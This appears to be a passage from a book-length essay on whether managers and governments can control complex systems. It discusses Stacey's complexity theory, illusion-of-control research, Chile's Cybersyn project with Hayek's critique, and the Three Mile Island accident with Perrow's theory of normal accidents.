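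But the line between events and interpretations is not very sharp. A warehouse manager looks for another job if she thinks her site will close, and trains new staff if she thinks it will stay open. A director who can reliably affect which she believes has some indirect control over what happens to the warehouse.

### Stacey's theory

Streatfield took his theory from his teacher Ralph Stacey, who worked on management at the University of Hertfordshire. In *The Challenge of Human Interdependence*, Stacey (2007) traces the usual view of management partly to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that individuals can use reason to choose their own goals and plan how to reach them. In the middle of the twentieth century, Ashby and others added the engineer's idea of a system. In the resulting view, the manager stands outside an organisation and adjusts it. Kant had warned against treating people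 as parts of a system, because a part serves the whole rather than its own ends.

Stacey prefers Hegel's view that people form their purposes, and even their minds, by dealing with one another. He calls his alternative "complex responsive processes". On this theory, an organisation is a pattern of interaction that people repeat and alter every day, so a manager cannot stand outside it and steer it.

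The theory begins with communication. Stacey uses the American philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that a gesture gets its meaning only together with the response to it. Suppose a director announces that no jobs are at risk. Whatever the director intended, the announcement was a reassurance if staff relax and a warning if they start applying for jobs elsewhere.

Stacey follows the sociologist Norbert Elias in treating power as a feature of relationships rather than something a person owns. People constrain and enable each other, and those whom others need more have more power. Everyone also chooses what to do next, either deliberately or from habit. As people respond to one another locally, wider patterns emerge that nobody planned, and small differences can grow into large ones.

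The main argument against control is Elias's: people can plan their own actions but not other people's, so nobody can plan how all the actions will combine. Stacey concludes that none of us can control the consequences of what we do.

That doesn't follow. A strong chess player cannot plan her opponent's moves, yet she reliably beats a beginner. Suppose nine managers each make a product launch somewhat earlier or later, independently and with no bias either way, and each one's effect has a standard deviation of one week. Together their effect has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 weeks. A tenth manager can bring the launch forward by 6 weeks. If the combined effect follows a normal distribution, then:

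chance of launching on time without her = 50%

chance of launching on time with her ≈ 98%

She can get the launch done on time, though she cannot say on which day it will happen. With a hundred other managers, the standard deviation would be 10 weeks, and her chance of launching on time would fall to about 73%. If the others resented her interference and slowed down by 6 weeks in response, her efforts would achieve nothing. How much control she has therefore depends on her power and on how people react to her, not just on the fact that they depend on each other.

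Elias was also more careful than Stacey. In a passage that Stacey quotes, Elias writes that no one is in charge, but adds that nobody can regulate the whole unless a large part of the people involved understand the pattern they form together. He thought they did not understand it, but people might partly meet this condition, for instance by collecting and sharing figures.

Stacey then claims that there is no persuasive evidence that organisations change, succeed or fail because of their leaders' designs. He says most studies find such designs useless or disruptive, but he names no studies. The Indian trial, whose main report appeared six years later, is evidence against his claim, though he could fairly reply that a list of 38 practices is not a design for a whole organisation. But he also wants leaders to join in local conversations and widen and deepen them, which is worth doing only if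 it makes a difference.

### Is it a paradox?

Streatfield and Stacey think managers should live with the paradox of control instead of resolving it. Stanley (2007), in *A review of The Paradox of Control in Organizations*, stresses that Streatfield does not deny control altogether, but describes managers who are not exactly in control of organisations that are not exactly out of control. For Streatfield, managing well means being able to keep taking part creatively in that situation.

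Much of the paradox disappears once we specify the goals. A logistics director may control whether medicines reach a warehouse this week but not whether two groups of staff come to trust each other. He also has no control over a competitor's next move or a new law. Control is relative to a goal, so he can be both "in control" and "not in control" without contradiction, just as someone who speaks French but not Greek can be both "fluent" and "not fluent".

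Streatfield's deeper point, though, is that managers do not form their intentions alone. Even when a powerful manager gets exactly what he wanted, he wanted it partly because of earlier conversations that nobody directed. This is surely true, but it doesn't take away his control over the result. A tenant may like a room at 20 degrees because her parents kept theirs at 20, but she still controls the temperature if the thermostat works.

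Where goals come from matters more for identifying the controller. If managers form a goal together, it may not belong to any one of them. Chin and colleagues allow for this by letting groups count as controllers. Their example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the name used by a group of mathematicians formed in France in the 1930s to put modern mathematics on a rigorous footing. Its members met regularly and criticised every draft together, so the group could set goals and reach them without a single author. The managers of two drug companies might likewise control a merger together even if none of them controlled it alone. They would still need a way to settle on a goal, which a crowd of people who merely influence one another may lack.

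### Perturbing a system without commanding it

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec take a stronger position in *Autopoietic Programs in an Autopoietic Ecology*, self-published in 2025. They build on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who thought society consists of communications, not people. As *Mind the Gap!* (2023) summarises his theory, communication organises itself without central control, and each social system responds to the others only on its own terms.

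"Autopoietic" means self-producing. A living cell makes the parts that keep it going, and in Luhmann's theory communications produce further communications. A court that fines a drug company for breaking the law, for example, disturbs the company but does not decide what it does next. Inside the company, the fine becomes an expense, and managers may respond by changing their conduct, raising prices or setting money aside for the next fine.

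According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec conclude that outsiders can only "perturb" a system, never control it, and call control a collapsing fantasy. They think politics behaves more like a turbulent ecology than a machine, with sudden shifts and a long history. They recommend replacing control with "attunement", which means intervening in ways that work within the system's own logic.

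Chin and colleagues reply that attunement works much like indirect control. Someone attuned to a system observes how it operates and shapes its conditions instead of giving orders, as does a company that guides its drivers through routes and bonuses. They therefore see the disagreement as partly one of framing, since one side stresses the limits on outsiders and the other stresses what outsiders can still do. They also warn that if we stop talking about control, we lose the words to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't.

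The reply is correct but incomplete. Everything responds in its own way, including a car, whose driver has to use the pedals. Perturbing a system in the right way can be a form of control if the system's response is regular enough for someone to learn and use. Without that regularity, attunement will fail too.

But Watson and Brezovec are right that social systems present a difficulty that cars do not. An engine works the same way after the driver has learned to use it, whereas a company's lawyers study the regulator and look for ways round the rules. A method of control that worked last year may stop working because people have noticed it, so the controller has to keep learning and may fall behind.

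Dave Snowden, a management consultant, defends control even in complex adaptive systems (CAS). In The Cynefin Co's *Control is key in managing a CAS* (2013), he answers the complexity writer Glenda Eoyang, who had suggested that the trick in a complex system is to give up control. Eoyang took control to imply predicting outcomes, which Snowden thinks is far too narrow a definition. His favourite example is a children's party. Sensible parents set boundaries, start an activity and watch what happens, then encourage what is going well and damp down what is not, rather than scripting every minute.

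Snowden even claims that a complex system needs more centralised and disciplined control than an ordered one, because somebody must set the boundaries, stay alert and decide where resources go. He supports this with everyday examples and a reference to the banks, not with measurements, and he has an interest in the claim because his company develops methods for managing complexity. His general point still holds. A parent can have a good deal of control over whether everyone gets home safely by six, but may have very little over whether a particular child enjoys a particular game.

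At the other extreme, McKie and Toledano (2018), in *Giving up the ghost*, write that control is an illusion from the perspective of complexity. They recommend "smart surrender", which means deliberately doing little or nothing for a time, but they alternate it with periods of amplifying or damping what happens, which is also Snowden's advice. Managers following either approach might well act in the same way, so the disagreement is largely about the word "control".

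### Whether a false belief can help

Perhaps managers should believe they are in control even where they are not. MacIntyre thought that this "moral fiction", as he called it, helped managers keep their power. Stacey adds that the illusion of control protects people from anxiety, but he does not recommend it because it also hides from them what they actually do at work.

Psychologists have studied such beliefs since Ellen Langer published *The Illusion of Control* in 1975. She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards showing football players. Some buyers chose their own card, and the seller handed cards to the rest. Choosing a card did not change the odds. When the experimenter later asked the buyers what they would sell their tickets for, those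 who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

The choosers asked for more than four times as much, which suggests that they confused choosing a card with influencing the outcome. But the price they asked is an indirect measure of what they believed. Some of them may have grown fond of their card, or feared that they would regret selling a winner they had picked. The experiment also did not test whether the illusion helped them.

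Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues came closer to that question in *Trading on Illusions* (2003), a study of 107 traders at four investment banks in the City of London. Each trader watched a line move on a screen, like a share price, and tried to raise it by pressing three keys. The researchers told the traders that the line moved partly at random and that the keys might have some effect, but the keys did nothing. The traders then rated how much they had raised the line, so a higher rating meant a greater illusion of control.

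The researchers compared these ratings with how well the traders did their real jobs. Traders with a stronger illusion of control scored worse on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. This counts against the idea that the illusion is useful, at least in a job where people need to notice when they are wrong. It doesn't prove that the illusion caused the poor results, because the researchers did not choose which traders had it. Everyone in the study was already a trader, so the study also cannot show whether some confidence helps people enter the profession.

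Other evidence seems to favour believing in control. Process Excellence Network, a trade site, describes an experiment in which people solved puzzles and proofread while a tape played. A group given a button to mute the tape solved five times as many puzzles and made a quarter as many proofreading errors, although nobody pressed it. This is a second-hand account and the effects look suspiciously large. If the figures are right, they suggest that people benefit from having control that they do not use. They do not support deceiving people about how much control they have, because the button would have worked and the group's belief was true.

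The favourite example among management writers is a story told by Karl Weick, an American organisational theorist. A small Hungarian unit gets lost in the snow in the Alps. The soldiers expect to die until one finds a map in his pocket. They calm down, make camp, wait out the storm and find their way back. Their lieutenant then discovers that the map shows the Pyrenees. *The Paradox of Project Control* (Bourne and Walker, 2005) retells the story as fact and suggests that the map helped because mountain ranges share an underlying logic.

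The events in Weick's story may never have happened. In 2006, Thomas Basbøll and Henrik Graham traced his version to a poem by the Czech writer and immunologist Miroslav Holub, published in English in 1977, whose wording Weick's closely matches. Holub credited the story to the Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who had served in the First World War. A poem based on a recollection is poor evidence for a claim about how people survive.

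Even if the story were true, it would show little, because soldiers who died after trusting a wrong map could not have told their story. And if the map did help these soldiers, it probably did so by calming them and getting them to make camp, which they could have done without any false belief about where they were.

The best case for a useful fiction is that people who think they have no control won't try anything, and so never find out what they could have changed. But one can try something without being sure that it will work. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of working. Introducing it at ten plants costs £50,000 and saves £200,000 if it works, while a trial at one plant costs £5,000 and shows whether it does. A director with accurate beliefs runs the trial first and pays the other £45,000 only if it succeeds:

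expected gain with a trial = 0.1 × (£200,000 − £45,000) − £5,000 = £10,500

A director who is certain of success sees no need for a trial and introduces the change everywhere:

expected gain without a trial = 0.1 × £200,000 − £50,000 = −£30,000

The accurate belief is enough to make the first director act, and it also makes her check. The false belief only adds a reason to skip the check. A person too anxious to act on a 10% chance might still do better with the false belief, but she would do even better if she were less anxious.

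Belief in control can also do harm when events upset a plan. Bourne and Walker, who draw on a project at a large Australian utility, describe senior managers who see an unforeseen problem as proof that a project is out of control. They demand more reports and add performance targets, or they insist on the original deadline after conditions have changed. This can make the project less stable, for instance by driving team members to resign. Managers who expected some deviation from the start would have less reason to react this way.

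### What the merger can show

The psychology also weakens Streatfield's memoir as evidence. If traders can feel that they control a line when they don't, a manager's feeling that he lacks control may be mistaken too. Streatfield was also Stacey's student, so he had learned to look for the kind of order that the theory describes, and his book appeared in a series that Stacey co-edited. The memoir shows that a senior manager with formal authority can find himself unable to direct much of what goes on around him, but not how common this is or how much the merger would have differed under other managers.

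By the test of difference, the leaders of the two companies clearly affected whether the merger happened, since they could have refused it. It is much harder to say whether they affected how well the staff worked together afterwards. The mills had comparison plants, but there is no comparison case in which SmithKline and Beecham merged under different management.

Reliability is no easier to judge. Abramson describes the leadership's goal as turning "we versus them" into a single global "us". This goal is reasonable but can't be measured as stated. The directors could have made it measurable by setting a target beforehand, for example the share of key staff who should remain after two years.

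There is some evidence that managers tried to correct mistakes. They responded to reactions they had not foreseen, and Abramson reports that the leadership hoped a standard approach to planning for future leaders would rebuild the loyalty the merger had damaged. This shows that they had noticed a problem, but it does not show whether they solved it in time. The merger itself was the largest decision and the hardest to correct, because companies that have combined their factories and staff cannot easily separate.

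The merger best meets the test of a change of aim, since two companies with separate plans became one with common plans. But neither leadership could have made this change alone. The same was true when SmithKline Beecham later sought a merger with Glaxo Wellcome. According to Bátiz-Lazo (2005), the first talks collapsed acrimoniously in 1998, and interest revived in 1999 when Jan Leschly announced his retirement from SmithKline Beecham. Streatfield could take this as a sign of how much depends on unplanned relationships, though it also suggests that who led the companies mattered a good deal.

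## Chile's attempt to steer its industry by telex

Between 1971 and 1973, the government of Chile tried to manage a large and growing part of the country's industry using one mainframe computer and a network of telex machines, which are typewriters that send text to one another over telecommunications lines. The designers called the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". Stafford Beer, the British management consultant who led the design, wanted the government to steer the factories while leaving most decisions to the people inside them. The historian Eden Medina points out in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the system was never completed, so any judgement of it has to separate what ran from what Beer only planned.

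### A government short of information

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970. He wanted to make Chile socialist while keeping elections, civil liberties and the rule of law, and he began by nationalising major industries. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. But according to Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in the first year had been on its list for takeover. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's explicit wishes, so the government did not fully control which companies it had to run.

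The government sent in new managers, known as interventors, and shared the jobs equally among the parties in its coalition. Some interventors were able and dedicated, while others were unqualified or corrupt. In some factories, workers refused to listen to a manager from another party. Economic statistics took about six months to collect, so a shortage could be over, or much worse, before a minister saw it in the figures.

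Fernando Flores, an engineer in his twenties, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of nationalisation. He knew Beer's books, and in July 1971 he wrote to ask Beer how to apply their ideas to the nationalised firms. Beer, who had run operations research at Britain's largest steel company, replied that he would give up any of his consulting contracts to work on this, and he arrived in Santiago that November. Allende approved the project but insisted that the system should decentralise power, involve workers and avoid bureaucracy.

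### The viable system model

Beer took the design from his book *Brain of the Firm* (1972), which the Chilean team read in manuscript. He used "viable system" to mean one that can survive. To do so, it must keep its important variables within safe limits and adapt when its surroundings change. He based his model on the human nervous system and claimed that every viable system, whether a body, a firm or a state, needs the same five functions, which he numbered from the bottom up.

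| Function | What it does | In one state enterprise | In the plan for CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Does the basic work | The plants | Committees for sectors such as textiles |
| System 2 | Carries figures between units and upwards | Reporting channels | Telex network and computer centre |
| System 3 | Manages daily operations as a whole | Director of operations | General management |
| System 4 | Plans for the future | Development department, which most firms lacked | Operations room and economic simulator |
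| System 5 | Sets the overall direction | Interventor | Senior management |

Beer wanted senior managers to hear about a factory only when it had a problem it could not solve. In the same way, a person out walking thinks about where to go and leaves the muscles to lower parts of the nervous system unless a foot starts to hurt. Beer also thought each part of a viable system contained the same five functions on a smaller scale, so the model could describe a workshop, a company or the whole country.

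The model is partly an answer to Ashby's law of requisite variety. Suppose each of 100 factories has its own problems and 10 possible responses to them. A minister who sends every factory the same order has only 10 orders to choose from. If each manager chooses separately, the factories together have 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of responses. The advantage shrinks when one factory's choice affects another's. If two mills want the same load of cotton, somebody has to decide between them, which is why Beer kept systems 2 and 3.

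Information also has to shrink on its way up. The engineers picked about five critical variables when they modelled a factory, so 100 enterprises with one model each would send about 500 figures a day. Beer's answer was a filter that passed on only the unusual ones. Suppose that 5% of the figures fall outside their normal range, which makes 25 warnings a day. Each warning goes first to the enterprise's own manager, who has a fixed time to deal with the problem before the next level hears about it. If the enterprises solve half of their outstanding problems every day, and *d* is the number of days allowed, then:

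warnings passed up per day = 25 / 2*ᵈ*

With one day's grace, 12 or 13 warnings would go up to the next level every day. With five days' grace, fewer than one a day would go up, but a factory with a problem it couldn't solve would wait five days for help. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom". This freedom is conditional, since people outside the factory set both the normal range and the deadline. Beer accepted that one division's needs must sometimes give way to those of others.

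### What ran

Cybersyn had four parts, and the telex network, called Cybernet, was the only one the government used regularly. Chile's state computer agency owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and offered the project time on one. The team therefore put most of its effort into communication. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the national telecommunications company was storing 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought but never installed. Beer's early reports describe control in "real time", but each firm could send its figures only once a day, and the team had trouble getting managers to do even that.

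Cyberstride was the statistical filter. If a factory's daily output falls from 100 tonnes to 90, the fall may be a one-day blip, a lasting drop to a new level or the start of a steady decline, and nobody can tell which from a single figure. The software used Bayesian forecasting, revising the probability of each explanation as new figures arrived, so that it could warn of a decline early without raising an alarm at every blip.

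A temporary version, written by consultants in London, produced its first printout in March 1972. For the permanent version, engineers had to study every nationalised enterprise and decide what to measure and what counted as normal. By May 1973, they had added 26.7% of the nationalised industries to the system, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. The figures come from Allende's message to Congress, and Medina adds that the system included these industries only "to some degree".

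The filter also didn't work as Beer had described. In his design, the people in the factory got the warning first and had time to act on it, which was supposed to protect their independence. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors.

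The economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let officials try out policies before adopting them, but it never got beyond experiments. When the team tested it on national statistics, the results were poor, and Beer and his colleagues blamed delays in the data. They may have been right, but a model can also fail because it leaves out something important, which better data would not fix.

The operations room became the symbol of the project. It had seven chairs in a circle and screens on the walls. It used large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer assumed that the men sitting there would not know how to type. The team finished a prototype in late December 1972, but nobody ever ran the economy from it, so photographs of the room make the project look more advanced than it was.

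### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. The strikers wanted to halt the economy, and food and fuel could no longer move normally through a country more than 4,000 km long. Flores set up an emergency centre that used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and which places most needed fuel and raw materials. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. An energy official at CORFO credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers.

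The government survived, and the network probably helped. But there were only 200 trucks. Even if better information had doubled the useful loads each one carried, they would have done the work of 400, or about 1% of what the strikers could normally move if each drove a similar truck. The network could have made a large difference only by getting a few essential loads to the right places, and nobody knows how many of those would have arrived anyway. The main witnesses worked for the project or the government, and Medina says the exact size of the network's contribution is open to question.

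During the strike, people read the telex messages and decided where to send the trucks. The rest of Cybersyn contributed little, because the operations room did not exist yet and the simulator did not work. The network did not end the strike, and Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet to resolve it.

After the strike, CORFO used the network to produce a daily report on production, transport and crises, which a messenger took to the presidential palace. The reports continued until September 1973. Their figures were several days old instead of six months old, which greatly improved the government's information about the economy.

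Flores became minister of the economy and lost faith in what technology could do about inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. Beer became more ambitious. He wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, and he had already proposed meters in people's homes to show the government whether they liked a politician's speech. Few of these ideas reached the factory floor. Engineers were told to consult workers' committees but often dealt with managers instead. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. A member of the team complained in 1973 that people accepted the work only as a tool for "more effective traditional management".

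Opponents thought the system was too powerful. A right-wing magazine announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. Rod Thomas, a management scholar, argues that critics who see Beer's model as a threat to freedom have not made clear what they mean by freedom, and he finds no sign that Chile's leaders were hostile to it. But the leaders' good intentions would not have prevented later leaders from misusing the system. Beer warned that his tools could become instruments of oppression if used without the rest of the design, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build something similar.

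On 11 September 1973, the armed forces overthrew the government and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and had the operations room dismantled.

### Hayek's objection

Long before Cybersyn, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could collect the knowledge needed to direct an economy. He was thinking more of "the particular circumstances of time and place" than of science. One person knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays, and another that a ship is about to leave half empty. Such facts change every day, and most disappear from statistics because statisticians have to group together things that differ in quality or location. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. A mechanic may hear that a loom is about to fail and be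 unable to explain how she knows.

For Hayek, decisions therefore have to stay with the "man on the spot". But that person also needs to know how his choices affect everyone else, and Hayek thought prices give him this information in a very compressed form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why. Hayek compared these people to an engineer watching a few dials.

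Suppose two factories each use 10 tonnes of tin, and the supply falls from 20 tonnes to 15. Factory A can replace a tonne of tin with another metal for £200, while Factory B has no good substitute and loses £2,000 for every tonne it goes without.

cost if A gives up 5 tonnes = 5 × £200 = £1,000

cost if each gives up 2.5 tonnes = 2.5 × £200 + 2.5 × £2,000 = £5,500

At any price rise between £200 and £2,000 a tonne, A switches to the other metal and B keeps its tin, though neither factory knows anything about the other. Cyberstride would have detected a factory's tin shortage once output fell, but it would not have shown which factory could best manage without tin. A committee would have had to ask the factories, and both would have had a reason to say they needed every tonne.

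Hayek went further in *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), his Nobel lecture in economics. He borrowed the term "organised complexity" for systems whose behaviour depends on how their parts are connected, so that averages cannot replace details. With enough facts about each player's attention, heart and muscles, we could probably predict the result of a ball game. Nobody can get these facts, but someone who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek called these "pattern predictions" and stressed that they have content because they can turn out false.

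He also warned that researchers tend to treat things as important because they can measure them. For example, the Cybersyn team included a measure of "social unease" in its factory models, defined as the share of workers on the payroll who were absent that day. Workers may miss work because they are angry at the manager, but also because of flu or a broken bus, and an angry workforce may still turn up every morning. The models tracked production, but inflation, hoarding, political quarrels and American pressure did much of the damage. Beer later admitted that the model could not adequately represent the changes of those years.

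Hayek concluded that people who want to improve society should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every detail. A gardener still has a good deal of control. She cannot decide where each leaf will grow, but she can choose to grow beans instead of roses, and she usually succeeds. Hayek's argument therefore rules out controlling an economy in detail but allows partial control of its general pattern. It challenges a government's claim that it can set the output of particular factories better than the people who buy from them and sell to them.

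### Beer's possible answer

Beer could reply that his filter was supposed to leave detailed knowledge in the factory and send Santiago only the problems that the factory could not solve. Hayek wrote that a central planner would have to find some way to leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the man on the spot, and Beer was proposing one. Beer's reason for wanting workers to model their own factories was also close to Hayek's argument. He said that nobody was better qualified to do it than a person who had spent a working life in the plant.

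He could add that prices in Chile were a poor source of information, because Allende's government had put controls on many of them. Hayek accepted that prices carry less information when they are rigid, and he would have told the government to remove the controls. But a government unwilling to do that still needed to know where the shortages were, and a telex network was better than waiting six months to find out.

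This is a good answer about who should decide, but a weaker one about what they need to know. A manager with full authority over a factory still needs some way to tell whether another factory needs the tin more. Beer had developed his methods inside companies, which also plan much of their work without internal markets but could look up the outside price of coal or steel. A government has fewer such prices to use as it plans more of the economy.

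The Chilean project cannot settle the argument, because Beer's method of protecting local decisions did not run as he had designed it. Neither its failure nor the network's success during the strike would be good evidence about his design. The project also lasted less than two years. During that time the United States greatly reduced its aid to Chile, used its influence to cut aid and bank credit from elsewhere, and funded the opposition, while much of Chilean business wanted the government to fall. An economy might have collapsed under these conditions with or without Cybersyn. A fair test would need an experiment like the one in the Indian mills, with similar factories randomly assigned to use the system or go without it, and a few quiet years to compare them.

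### Decisions that nobody answers for

Beer's ideas have recently come back as an explanation of how organisations go wrong. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British writer Dan Davies applies them to decisions for which nobody seems to be responsible. In one of his examples, from 1999, staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, put 440 squirrels through a shredder after they arrived from Beijing without the right papers. The staff were carrying out a government order, and the officials behind it were applying a general policy, so nobody had to decide whether shredding the squirrels was a good idea.

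Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink. It cuts the feedback between the people a decision affects and anyone who could change it. A passenger who complains about a cancelled flight talks to a gate agent who did not cancel it and cannot restore it, while the manager who set the policy never hears the complaint. In Davies's view, people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it.

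Every large organisation has to discard most of the information it could collect, and rules save managers from considering each case. A rule becomes an accountability sink when it also filters out signs that it is failing. If engineers had set Cyberstride's normal range for absences too wide, for example, workers could have stayed away in protest for months without triggering a warning, and neither the manager nor the minister would have decided to ignore them. Software makes it even easier to lose track of who should answer for a result.

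Beer liked to say that the purpose of a system is what it does, because there is no point in claiming that its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. On this view, a complaints desk that never changes a decision is there to absorb complaints. The slogan is a useful warning against trusting official descriptions, but it is a bad way to judge control, because a system can never miss a goal that we infer from its results.

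Davies chose cases that had gone wrong, so they do not show how common accountability sinks are. They also support the sceptics about control less than they seem to. The people at the airport may have had no control over what happened to the squirrels, but somebody could have added an exception to the policy on animals without papers. Whoever could have done so did not get the information in time.

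### Applying the four tests

Cybersyn probably passes the test of difference during the strike, when officials used the network to redirect trucks and fuel. The evidence is much weaker than for the Indian mills, because there was no comparable country without the network. There is hardly any evidence for ordinary production. Comparing factories inside and outside the system would not help much, because Allende's figures imply that the industries inside it earned about 2.7 times as much on average as those outside. An interventor at an electrical appliance maker reported that workers used the production figures to set bonuses and found them motivating. But the factory stopped work on Cybersyn when he left, much as the mills dropped practices when their managers moved on.

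In October 1972, Beer set the project's goal as making Chilean industry "fully effective in one year". He gave no margin and no measure of effectiveness, so nobody can tell how close he came. A narrower goal, such as receiving usable figures from 95% of enterprises every day, would have allowed a fair test of reliability.

The project improved the government's ability to find errors far more than its ability to fix them. It cut the delay in economic reports from six months to a few days, which gave officials a chance to act in time. They could act during the strike because they had trucks to send. They learned about inflation and the loss of foreign credit sooner, but had few effective responses to either, and they had none to a military coup.

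Officials needed only weeks to turn the network from a system for reporting factory output into one for keeping the country supplied during a strike. But Allende and Beer wanted a much larger change, with workers helping to run the factories and the whole economy becoming socialist. Engineers still talked mainly to managers, who wanted better tools for the job they already did. The armed forces ended the attempt before anyone could find out whether more time would have helped.

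## Three Mile Island and the control of hazardous plants

On 28 March 1979, the crew of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania let its cooling water escape for more than two hours because they thought it had too much. In some ways, operators of a nuclear power plant have a much easier job than the officials in Chile, who knew the factories they tried to steer mainly through a few daily figures. Engineers designed every part of the plant and know the physical laws it obeys, and the control room gets new readings all the time. If people can fully control any complex system, it should be one like this. The accident led Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, to argue that no management can rule out disasters in such plants.

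### The accident

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which turned into steam and drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with steam above it, kept the reactor's water at the right pressure. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident almost second by second. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps began to stop, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the company had not fixed it. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened as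 designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, an emergency shutdown that engineers call a scram.

After the scram stopped the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as the reaction had. That was enough to wreck the core if it ran out of water.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The light did not show the valve's position, but the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

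About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. Less than three minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, turned one pump off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and he thought the system was about to fill completely. Instructors had taught the crew to prevent this, because pressure is harder to control when the system is full, and the system may be damaged.

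The operators could not check the water level in the reactor itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The staff assumed that if the pressurizer had enough water, the reactor did too. But about five and a half minutes into the accident, the reactor's water began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. The level on the pressurizer's gauge rose as the reactor emptied. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

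There were other signs of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But that pipe usually ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, told the Kemeny Commission he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Later the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew followed their training and turned the pumps off.

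At 6:22 a.m., the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. It is not clear whose idea this was. A representative of the reactor's supplier had asked by telephone about the valve, but Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and also said the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restored the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour, and by then part of the core could no longer be saved.

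The thick concrete building around the reactor kept in most of the radioactive material. The NRC puts the average extra dose for the 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. The plant was badly damaged, and the Kemeny Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

### Where the control loop broke

The plant had an automatic control loop and a human one. The automatic loop sensed the falling pressure and cut power to the relief valve, but the valve didn't move, so the loop failed at the last step. It was then up to the operators to close the backup valve, but their loop failed at every step.

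| What went wrong | Step of the loop |
|---|---|
| The relief valve stayed open after its power went off | Intervening |
| The panel light did not show the valve's position | Sensing |
| For eight minutes, the crew missed two closed valves that blocked the emergency feedwater | Sensing |
| Frederick cut the emergency cooling because the pressurizer looked too full | Deciding |
| The shift supervisor explained away the hot pipe | Deciding |
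| The crew closed the backup valve after more than two hours | Intervening, too late |

The crew's bad decisions would have made sense if the reactor had been full of water. Their model of the plant was wrong, and the instruments gave them little reason to doubt it. They had the means to respond, since the pumps could deliver ten times as much water as they allowed. In Ashby's terms, the plant had enough intrinsic variety to deal with the leak, but a rule about full systems reduced its effective variety.

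The slower feedback loop, through which the companies and the regulator should have learned from earlier accidents, had already failed. Operators at another plant had switched off the emergency cooling in a similar accident, with no serious harm. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the Three Mile Island reactor, warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. He urged his company to send operators clear instructions, but nobody had done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident thirteen months later.

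The Kemeny Commission concluded that poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and neglected warnings had made an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable". But it recommended fixing these faults, so it meant that an accident was inevitable unless they were fixed, which is a weaker claim than Perrow's.

### Normal accidents

Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission in 1979 and expanded his argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two features made a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not expect and the operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that there is little slack between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant has both features, whereas a university is complex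 but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days.

Even careful engineers cannot check every combination of failures to find the dangerous ones. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three, most of them harmless.

Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He compared them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

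Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding more safety devices, the usual remedy, makes a plant more complex and may create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

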